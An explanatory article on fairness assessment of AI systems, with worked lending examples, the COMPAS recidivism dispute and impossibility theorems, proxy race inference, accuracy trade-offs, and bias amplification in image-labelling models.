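# Fairness assessment of AI systems in training and deployment

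## What a fairness assessment measures

A fairness assessment tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats groups of people differently, for example by refusing loans to one group more often than to another, or by making more mistakes about its members. Most of these systems are models that learn patterns from past records and apply them to new cases, such as those that banks use to score credit, employers use to filter CVs, and courts use to estimate who will reoffend. Assessments usually compare protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Some also look for bias amplification, where the link between group and outcome is stronger in a model's outputs than in its training data.

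A model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) follow Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum in tracing such bias to social institutions, technical design choices and the setting in which people use the system. Deleting race or sex from the data may not help, because other variables can stand in for them as proxies, as a postcode can for race. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) trained fraud-detection models on public synthetic data and found that removing gender from the inputs did not reduce bias, probably because of such proxies. Assessors therefore examine how a model affects each group, whatever its inputs.

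### One lending model, several tests

Take an invented bank whose model predicts which applicants would default on a loan. The bank refuses everyone the model flags and lends to the rest. Group A and group B each send 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 in group A and 300 in group B would default if they got the money. Those shares, 20% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. A confusion matrix sets the model's predictions against what people would really do:

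| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused (true positives) | 120 | 180 |
| Would default, approved (false negatives) | 80 | 120 |
| Would repay, refused (false positives) | 80 | 120 |
| Would repay, approved (true negatives) | 720 | 580 |

All the common measures are fractions of these eight numbers.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share approved | 800/1,000 = 80% | 700/1,000 = 70% | Demographic parity (equal selection rates) | Fails |
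| Impact ratio: selection rate divided by the highest group's rate | 1 | 70/80 = 0.875 | Four-fifths rule (at least 0.8) | Passes |
| False positive rate: share refused among those who would repay | 80/800 = 10% | 120/700 = 17.1% | Equal false positive rates | Fails |
| False negative rate: share approved among those who would default | 80/200 = 40% | 120/300 = 40% | Equal false negative rates | Passes |
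| Share who would default among those refused | 120/200 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% | Predictive parity | Passes |

Equalised odds requires both error rates to match across groups, so the difference in false positive rates is enough for the model to fail. The bank can truthfully answer that its refusals are equally accurate in both groups, since 60% of refused applicants in each would have defaulted. But reliable applicants from group B are refused 1.7 times as often as reliable applicants from group A, so their complaint is also true. Retuning the model would not resolve the dispute, because no model can meet both standards when its predictions are imperfect and the groups have different default rates. The COMPAS court score made this conflict famous.

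The two sides divide by different totals. Error rates are calculated among people who would behave the same way, such as everyone who would repay, whereas predictive parity compares outcomes among people who received the same prediction. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) describes this difference as reading the confusion matrix horizontally or vertically. A stricter version of predictive parity also covers approved applicants. The invented model fails it because 90% of approved applicants in group A would repay (720 of 800), compared with 83% in group B (580 of 700).

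Which outcome counts as "positive" is a convention. In a similar loan example, *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) treats repayment as the positive outcome, so a false positive is a loan that is not repaid, not a wrongful refusal. Anyone comparing error rates from two assessments first has to check which convention each one uses.

Unlike the other tests, demographic parity ignores whether applicants would actually repay. A perfect model would refuse only the 200 future defaulters in group A and the 300 in group B, so it would approve 80% and 70% of the two groups, the same rates as the flawed model. Garg and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ. The argument for using demographic parity anyway is that unequal treatment can cause base rates to differ. If earlier lenders charged group B higher interest, they caused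 some of its extra defaults, and a test that accepts those defaults as given will let a model carry the disadvantage into new lending decisions.

Selection rates are also more practical to measure, because they require only a list of decisions. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) notes that error-rate tests need the true outcome for everyone, including people who received a negative prediction. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the half of the confusion matrix above that covers them is guesswork.

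The four-fifths rule rests on such a list. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion, so applying it to loans extends it beyond its original scope. According to the text published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Under the same paragraph, a smaller gap may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. The bank's ratio of 0.875 is above the threshold, but if the true approval rates were equal, a gap of ten percentage points would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million samples of this size. The result also depends on comparing approval rates, since group B's refusal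 rate is 1.5 times the other group's.

Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem by making large disparities look small. Suppose a fraud filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of men's genuine payments and 0.2% of women's. The difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but women's genuine payments are blocked twice as often. Kamalaruban and colleagues divided each gap by the larger of the two rates, which revealed biases in their fraud models that had gone unnoticed. In the example above, this method gives a gap of 50%.

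### Scores and calibration

Most models produce a score, and someone then chooses the cut-off. Calibration concerns the score itself and requires a given score to correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in every group. If 30% of group A applicants with a score of 0.3 default, the same should be true of group B applicants with that score. Garg and colleagues distinguish this from a stronger condition, which also requires the score to equal the true probability. A bank could meet the weaker condition with scores from 1 to 10, provided that each score meant the same risk in every group.

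A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, which pools everyone beyond the cut-off. Suppose the bank refuses applicants at two risk levels, 50% and 70%, and both figures are accurate in both groups. If group A's 200 refused applicants are split evenly between the levels, 60% of them would default. If 250 of group B's 300 refused applicants are at the higher level, about 67% of them would default.

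Calibration is also easy to achieve with a bad score. The bank could ignore everything it knows about individuals in group B and give all 1,000 a score of 0.3. Since 300 of them would default, the score would be perfectly calibrated. But with a cut-off of 0.25, the bank would refuse the whole group, including the 700 who would have repaid.

### Comparing individuals

All these tests compare group averages, which can be equal even when individuals are treated arbitrarily. The bank could reach demographic parity by approving 100 of group B's refused applicants at random. Both groups would then have an 80% approval rate, but two people with identical files could get different decisions.

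Individual fairness, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalised, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Grazioso and colleagues explain that the measure of similarity has to come from outside the mathematics, and that people rarely agree on one. For example, someone has to make a moral judgement about whether an applicant with a two-year career break is similar to one without it before anyone can treat the question statistically. One compromise is to compare groups only among people who are alike in some respect that seems legitimate, such as credit history. But if credit history is a proxy for race, holding it constant may hide the disparity.

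In a counterfactual test, the assessor doesn't have to define which applicants are similar, because the assessor creates the similar pairs. The assessor gives the system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership and compares the outputs. Researchers used a similar method earlier to study human employers. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes an influential experiment in which researchers switched white-sounding and African American-sounding names on otherwise identical CVs. To test the bank's system, an assessor might submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the first name. If 950 pairs receive matching decisions, 40 succeed only under the name typical of group A, and 10 succeed only under the other name, the evidence is in the 50 mismatched pairs, which favor group A four to one.

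The test is good at detecting when a system responds directly to a sign of group membership, such as a name, but poor at detecting proxies. A model that never receives names will always pass a name-swapping test, even if it uses postcodes to the same effect. Names can suggest age or social class as well as race, so a gap in results may have more than one explanation.

### Small groups and combined characteristics

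With 700 approvals among 1,000 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for group B's approval rate runs from about 67% to 73%. (A method that produces 95% intervals captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.) With 14 approvals among 20 applicants, the observed rate is still 70%, but the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Compared with group A's 80%, that gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.07, a range too wide to show whether the result is a pass or a fail. In a group this small, one approval can change the result, since 13 approvals out of 20 give a ratio of 0.81, which passes, and 12 give 0.75, which fails. Error rates are even less certain than selection rates because they use only part of each group. Where numbers are too small, the EEOC's text allows agencies to consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

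Small numbers would matter less if assessors could stick to large groups, and they cannot. Imagine 2,000 loan applicants in four sets of 500, with these approval rates:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| White | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Both | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An assessor who checks race and sex separately finds perfect parity on both, but Black women have an impact ratio of 0.67 compared with Black men or white women. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues named this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix a result. Grazioso and colleagues treat it as a reason to measure intersectional groups explicitly.

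Combining attributes leaves fewer people in each group. Six racial categories, two sexes and five age bands make 60 combinations, so 2,000 applicants leave an average of 33 in each. Sixty separate tests at the usual 5% significance level will also produce about three false alarms in a model with no disparities. Kearns and colleagues address this by weighting each subgroup's disparity by its size, which keeps noise from dominating the result but gives little weight to a severe harm to a very small group.

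### Finding out who belongs to which group

The assessor can't do any of these calculations without knowing who is in which group, and often nobody has recorded it. The direct solution is to ask people. Under the 1978 guidelines, US employers should keep records of their selection procedures' impact by sex, race and ethnic group, and agencies may in some circumstances draw an adverse inference if an employer doesn't. Elsewhere the law may restrict the collection of such data, or people may decline to answer. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) observes a further problem with photographs, which is that the labels in image collections mostly record how an annotator perceived a person, since the people pictured rarely supplied the information themselves.

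Where there are no records, US assessors commonly infer race from surname and address. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), and *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, published an assessment of its own use of it in 2014. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) sets out the ingredients. For a person with surname *s* living in area *g*, the probability of belonging to racial group *r* is

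P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

where P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, usually from census tables, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% white, and that a neighbourhood holds 0.03% of all Black residents of the country and 0.01% of all white residents. The products are 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, so someone with that name and address has a two-thirds probability of being Black.

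The BISG formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) calls this a useful simplification that probably fails in practice, and lists narrow racial categories among the method's other limits. BISG also needs a table of names by race, which is partly why it is used mostly in the United States. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a variant that uses lists of names typical of each group instead.

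A harder problem is that a fairness metric calculated from these probabilities can miss a real disparity. Suppose 300 applicants all have that surname and address, 200 of them Black and 100 white, and the bank approves 120 of the Black applicants (60%) and 90 of the white ones (90%). The assessor sees only 210 approvals among 300 people, each two-thirds likely to be Black. Counting each person as two-thirds Black and one-third white gives both groups an approval rate of 70%, which hides the 30-point gap. Assigning everyone to the more likely race leaves no white applicants to compare. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) finds that the weighted count tends to understate disparities, while assigning race by a probability threshold can overstate or understate them, depending on the threshold.

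More data of the same kind would not recover the missing gap. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus and Mao, 2019) proved that proxies generally cannot determine the common disparity measures exactly. In the example, 210 approvals are compatible with any Black approval rate from 55% to 100%, and an assessment should report such a range. Proxy errors are large enough to matter in real lending. *STRATA* (2025) cites work on small-business loans in which they distorted measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

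A counterfactual test avoids the problem of finding out applicants' groups, because the assessor invents the applicants and knows which group each one signals. However, it does not show how real applicants have fared.

### Where to test and where to correct

An assessor can examine a system at several stages, and the metrics above apply mainly to the middle ones. The earliest stage is examining the training data. Brookings recommends checking which records the developer dropped or filled in, and whether a hiring dataset contains enough successful hires from each subgroup, since a diverse applicant pool is not sufficient.

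A fairness assessment also examines the prediction target, which is what the model learns to predict. An employer who wants good workers may train a model on performance reviews, which partly reflect how a workplace treated people. The choice of target deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the error-rate tests in the lending example assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. A model that predicts biased reviews equally accurately for every group can therefore pass all of them.

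Once a model is trained, the assessor can run it on records held back from training and fill in the confusion matrix. The organisation can then pilot the system on a limited set of real cases, which can reveal that new applicants differ from old ones or that staff follow the scores selectively. Measurement needs to continue during live use because the system's decisions shape its future data. If a bank refuses most of group B, it collects few records of group B repaying and has few such examples for training its next model.

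How much an assessor can find depends on what they can access. A bias audit is an assessment carried out or checked by someone other than the system's developer or user, but what auditors do varies widely. Brookings describes an audit for the hiring company HireVue in which the auditor read the documentation of a single assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but did not independently analyse data or models.

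Corrections fall into three families, named for their timing relative to training:

- Before training (pre-processing), the developer changes the data, for instance by giving more weight to group B applicants who repaid.
- During training (in-processing), the developer changes the learning objective, so that the model pays a penalty for unequal error rates as well as for wrong predictions.
- After training (post-processing), the developer leaves the model alone and changes its outputs, for instance by setting a more lenient cut-off for group B.

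The last is the easiest to apply to a finished product, but it is harder to defend in a US court than the others because it explicitly treats people differently based on their group.

### Two legal concepts of discrimination

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral but lacks sufficient justification. Counterfactual tests are mostly relevant to disparate treatment, and selection rates to disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which involved an employer that required high school diplomas and test scores unrelated to the work, the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment discrimination statute, to cover disparate impact. Congress added the concept to the statute in 1991. A plaintiff must show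 that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. European Union law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Grazioso and colleagues stress that a statistical gap does not by itself prove indirect discrimination under EU law, though it can require the other side to justify its practice.

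The two concepts can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. On 9 June 2026, the US Justice Department built on this conflict in an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion declares the EEOC's guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, unconstitutional, arguing that they pressure employers to make decisions by race. It would limit liability to practices that suggest likely intentional discrimination, and would accept almost any rational business purpose as a defence.

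The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. The EEOC planned to finalise its withdrawal of the guidelines' interpretive rules in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. The statute has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue over disparate impact. An employer that stops measuring selection rates therefore still faces that legal risk, but without the evidence it would need to defend itself.

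## The COMPAS dispute: why fairness metrics conflict

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, the US company Northpointe, replied that the tool's predictions were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Both sides used data from the same Florida county, and both had a valid point. Several groups of researchers then proved that no imperfect score could have met both sides' standards of fairness, because the county's Black and white defendants had different recorded rates of reoffending.

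### ProPublica's test and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the test. Reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward County sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed at that stage. They used names and dates of birth to match the scores to criminal records up to April 2016. They then checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75% of them.

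ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, because Northpointe's guide says the score predicts new offences over that period. Traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. To calculate error rates, the reporters dropped anyone without two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as predictions of reoffending.

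| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it missed white defendants 1.7 times as often as Black defendants. The disparity remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, though the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the current charge and actual reoffending, the reporters found that Black defendants were still 45% more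 likely to get a medium or high score.

Northpointe's researchers argued that the right test was predictive parity, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). The last row of the table shows that 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. A judge therefore learns roughly the same thing from a flag for either group, and the small difference suggests that the tool was, if anything, slightly lenient towards Black defendants. The individual scores were also close to calibrated. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

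Northpointe also criticised ProPublica's samples. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had included people with shorter follow-up only in an analysis that takes time into account. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that the two-year dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error inflated the share of flagged people who reoffended, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did.

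### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from predictive parity and unequal base rates. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who reoffend. The tool correctly flags this many people:

true positives = (1 − FNR) × p × N

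For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. With a PPV of 0.6, for instance, there are 0.4/0.6, or two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical, so any difference in p produces a difference in FPR. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in both groups, and that each has 1,000 people:

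| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of them) | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags) | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

In the group with the higher base rate, a larger share of people are wrongly flagged and a smaller share do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is higher. A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but only by doing worse on another measure. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the same PPV for both races and lowered the Black false positive rate to match the white one, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% in ProPublica's table.

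### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the stronger form: each score equals the true frequency of the outcome in both groups.
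- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The core of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

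(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is 0.6, x must be 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, but about 0.27 in a group with a base rate of 0.4. Both x and y can match across the groups only when the base rates are equal or when prediction is perfect, meaning y is 1 and x is 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates.

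When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but a useful score may still fail to. Giving everyone the same score would meet them but would not help a court distinguish between defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that two groups with the same average risk can have different false positive rates if one contains more high-risk people.

### What remains possible

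Although the theorem rules out meeting all the criteria exactly, improving one metric need not worsen another. If the tool in the worked example improved to a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 20% and 13%. The gap between them would shrink from 14 percentage points to 7, and predictive parity would still hold.

Small tolerances also help a great deal. With the same base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, these two sets of results are both arithmetically possible:

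| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 65% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 29% |

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied a relaxed version of the problem, in which no metric may differ by more than five points between groups. In experiments on five real datasets, they found large sets of models that came close to equality on all three metrics, even with moderate differences in base rates. Such models were often easier to find when the decision-maker could select only a few people, for example for loans or interviews. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets in which the conflict was also smaller in practice than the theory suggests.

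Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score meets the three conditions to within 1%, then either its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates differ by no more than 10.5 percentage points. Broward's recorded base rates differ by 12 points, so a score could not meet the conditions that closely there unless its predictions were nearly perfect. At a tolerance of 5%, the limit rises to about 32 points, so the theorem no longer rules out a less accurate score that meets the conditions, though it does not prove that one exists.

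*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria, however long, can certify that a model is fair, although approximate fairness is still achievable.

### The argument for equal error rates

Someone still has to decide which metric takes priority, as Amsterdam did for a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. In criminal justice, the argument for equal error rates starts from the people harmed by mistakes. A defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged, not whether flags are equally reliable across races. In Broward County, that chance was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

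Chouldechova connected these rates to punishment. Under a simple policy that gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average difference between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is

(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × (Black FPR − white FPR)

If a COMPAS flag adds 12 months to a sentence, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. Among defendants who do reoffend, Black defendants serve 2.4 months more on average, because COMPAS flags a larger share of them. The gap in false positive rates persisted among people with few or no prior offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours.

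Chouldechova limits the argument to uses where a high score brings a harsher penalty. But some US agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and in those cases a high score may benefit the person.

### The argument for one threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues start instead from a court's decision whether to detain a defendant. Detention prevents any violent crime the defendant would have committed, but it does social and economic harm. If that harm is the same for everyone, the best rule is to detain each person whose risk exceeds a fixed level, regardless of race. Equalizing false positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each race. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6, so a white defendant who scores 5 would be detained and a Black defendant with the same score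 would not.

To estimate the cost of such rules, the researchers built their own risk model from the records of 3,377 Broward defendants. They kept the share detained at 30% and compared each fairness rule with a single threshold:

| Rule | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
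| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single threshold would have released the person. But that threshold would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%, respectively.

Defenders of the single threshold also object that false positive rates are a poor guide to how a court treats people, because they depend on who is in the group as well as on the cut-off. If police began arresting many more Black people who posed almost no risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, although no defendant would be better off.

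Calibrated scores can still discriminate, as when the bank in the lending example gave everyone in group B the same score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious designer could use the same method to spare a group from detention. If the designer gave every white defendant the group's average risk score, which is below the cut-off for detention, but used prior arrests to sort Black defendants by risk, everyone the court detained would be Black.

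COMPAS scores were also less well calibrated by sex than by race. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Using a single cut-off for both sexes therefore holds women to a stricter standard. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Both sides of the dispute relied on arrest records, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people ProPublica counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without being caught.

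Arrest records would distort the comparison if police caught reoffenders in one group more often. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but police arrest 80% of reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records would then show base rates of 40% and 30%. A score calibrated to those records would rate the first group as riskier even though its true risk was the same, and it would still pass Northpointe's test. ProPublica's error rates would also be unreliable because they are calculated from the same records.

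Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that using rearrest to measure crime undermines estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. If rearrest is a biased measure, a model that predicts it less well may not be worse at predicting crime. They also used causal methods to separate bias in the Broward data from bias that a model adds, and found that common regression models amplified the data's racial bias.

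Their criticism weakens the estimate of a 7% increase in violent crime, which also relies on arrests. The criticism probably applies less to violent crime than to crime overall, because police solve a larger share of violent offences. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Without such data, it is just as hard to show that a fairness correction brings predictions closer to the truth.

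A score may also mostly measure something other than what it is meant to. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing whether a model predicts rearrest better than it predicts traits it should not be measuring, such as race or being under 25. Age is a realistic concern with COMPAS because, in ProPublica's analysis, it was the strongest predictor of a higher score. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as middle-aged defendants with similar records.

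### How much accuracy fairness costs in practice

Recent estimates of how fairness constraints affect accuracy vary widely, even on the Broward data. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that some models moved up to 33% closer to demographic parity with almost no loss of accuracy, but that in other cases small gains reduced accuracy by nearly a third. In *FAIRPLAI* (2025), fairness constraints changed accuracy by at most six percentage points on five datasets, including COMPAS. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found that accuracy generally fell as fairness rose on four datasets, and that the size of the drop depended partly on how far the original model was from the fairness target.

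In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied the same post-processing correction, a separate cut-off for each group, to models in eight evaluations. Its effect also varied with the initial gap in selection rates. The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where the rates initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where they differed by less than 5 points.

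Some of the failures came from very small groups. The COMPAS test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When they were included, the correction appeared to widen the gap for two of the three models. When Narla excluded groups of fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap for all three, and the number of successful evaluations rose from 9 to 13 of 14.

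On COMPAS, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points. On law school data, three models removed almost all of the gap, but one lost 1 point of accuracy and the other two lost about 15 and 16. Part of these losses may be unrelated to fairness, because the correction also changed the definition of accuracy that the cut-offs were meant to maximise.

A model can also score well on fairness while harming every group. In Narla's test on consumer loans, one model initially flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest. After the correction the ratio was close to 1, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, even though only 20% defaulted.

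In some settings, accuracy and fairness improve together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied US property tax assessments using 26 million home sales. Assessors often know little about individual homes, so their estimates tend towards the local average. As a result, owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes pay too little. Adding more information about each property to simulated assessment models usually improved accuracy, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Fairness here meant taxing homes in proportion to their value, rather than equalising error rates. The researchers explain that a trade-off becomes unavoidable only when no available change to a model can improve both accuracy and fairness, and that current assessments are well short of that point.

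## Image models that exaggerate the skew in their training data

To detect bias amplification, an assessor compares a model's outputs with the data it learned from, whereas ProPublica and Northpointe both compared COMPAS's predictions with later arrests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made the comparison with training data in *Men Also Like Shopping*, for models that label photographs. In one set of training images, the cook was a woman in 67% of the cooking scenes. A model trained on those images labeled the cook as a woman in 84% of the cooking scenes it identified in new photographs.

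### Measuring the exaggeration

The researchers studied two tasks. In the first, a model had to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it, using about 60,000 images of 212 activities from a dataset called imSitu. In the second, a model had to identify 66 kinds of object, and the gender of the person pictured with them, in images from the MS-COCO collection. For each activity or object o and each group g, they calculated a bias score:

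b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images in which o appears with group g, and the sum is over all groups. The score for cooking and women is therefore 0.67 in the training images. With two groups, a score above 0.5 means that o appears more often with g than with the other group.

Write b* for the score in the training data and b̃ for the score in the model's predictions. The average exaggeration is then:

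mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)]

|O| is the number of activities or objects, and the sum includes only pairs that already lean towards the group in training. Cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17, well above the averages of 0.042 for activities and 0.040 for objects on the test images.

On a separate set of development images, the model amplified the skew for only 46% of activities. Amplification was larger where the training data were more lopsided, averaging 0.072 among activities with at least a 70:30 split between men and women. Men made up 40% of the people serving in the training images but 12% in the model's predictions. They made up 88% of the people tuning something, such as an instrument, in the training images, and the model predicted only men.

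### Why the best guess exaggerates

Training a model to be accurate can make it exaggerate a skew in its data when pictures are unclear. Suppose that 67% of cooking images show women and that some new pictures are too dark to show the cook's gender. Guessing "woman" every time would be right 67% of the time. Guessing "woman" at random in 67% of cases would preserve the original proportions but be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). The most accurate model therefore labels all of these cooks as women, which raises the proportion of women among them from 67% to 100%.

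Most collections contain both clear and ambiguous pictures. Suppose a collection has 200 cooking scenes, half clear and half ambiguous, and the cook is a woman in 67% of each half. The model labels the clear half correctly, with 67 women, and labels all 100 ambiguous cooks as women, so it labels 167 of the 200 cooks (83.5%) as women. That is close to the 84% in the imSitu experiment, although Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many of their pictures were ambiguous.

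The models chose all the labels for a picture jointly, so they could also use context. A model that recognises a cooking scene becomes more likely to label a blurred object "spatula", which is useful, but also more likely to label a blurred person "woman".

### Correcting a whole batch of predictions

A single picture has no gender ratio, so a correction to the ratio has to cover many pictures at once. Zhao and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and applied what they called corpus-level constraints to its predictions, which makes this a post-processing method. For each activity, the predicted share of men had to stay within a margin γ of the share in training:

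b* − γ ≤ men predicted / (men predicted + women predicted) ≤ b* + γ

They set γ at 0.05. Men were 33% of the cooks in training, so the permitted range for cooking was 28% to 38%.

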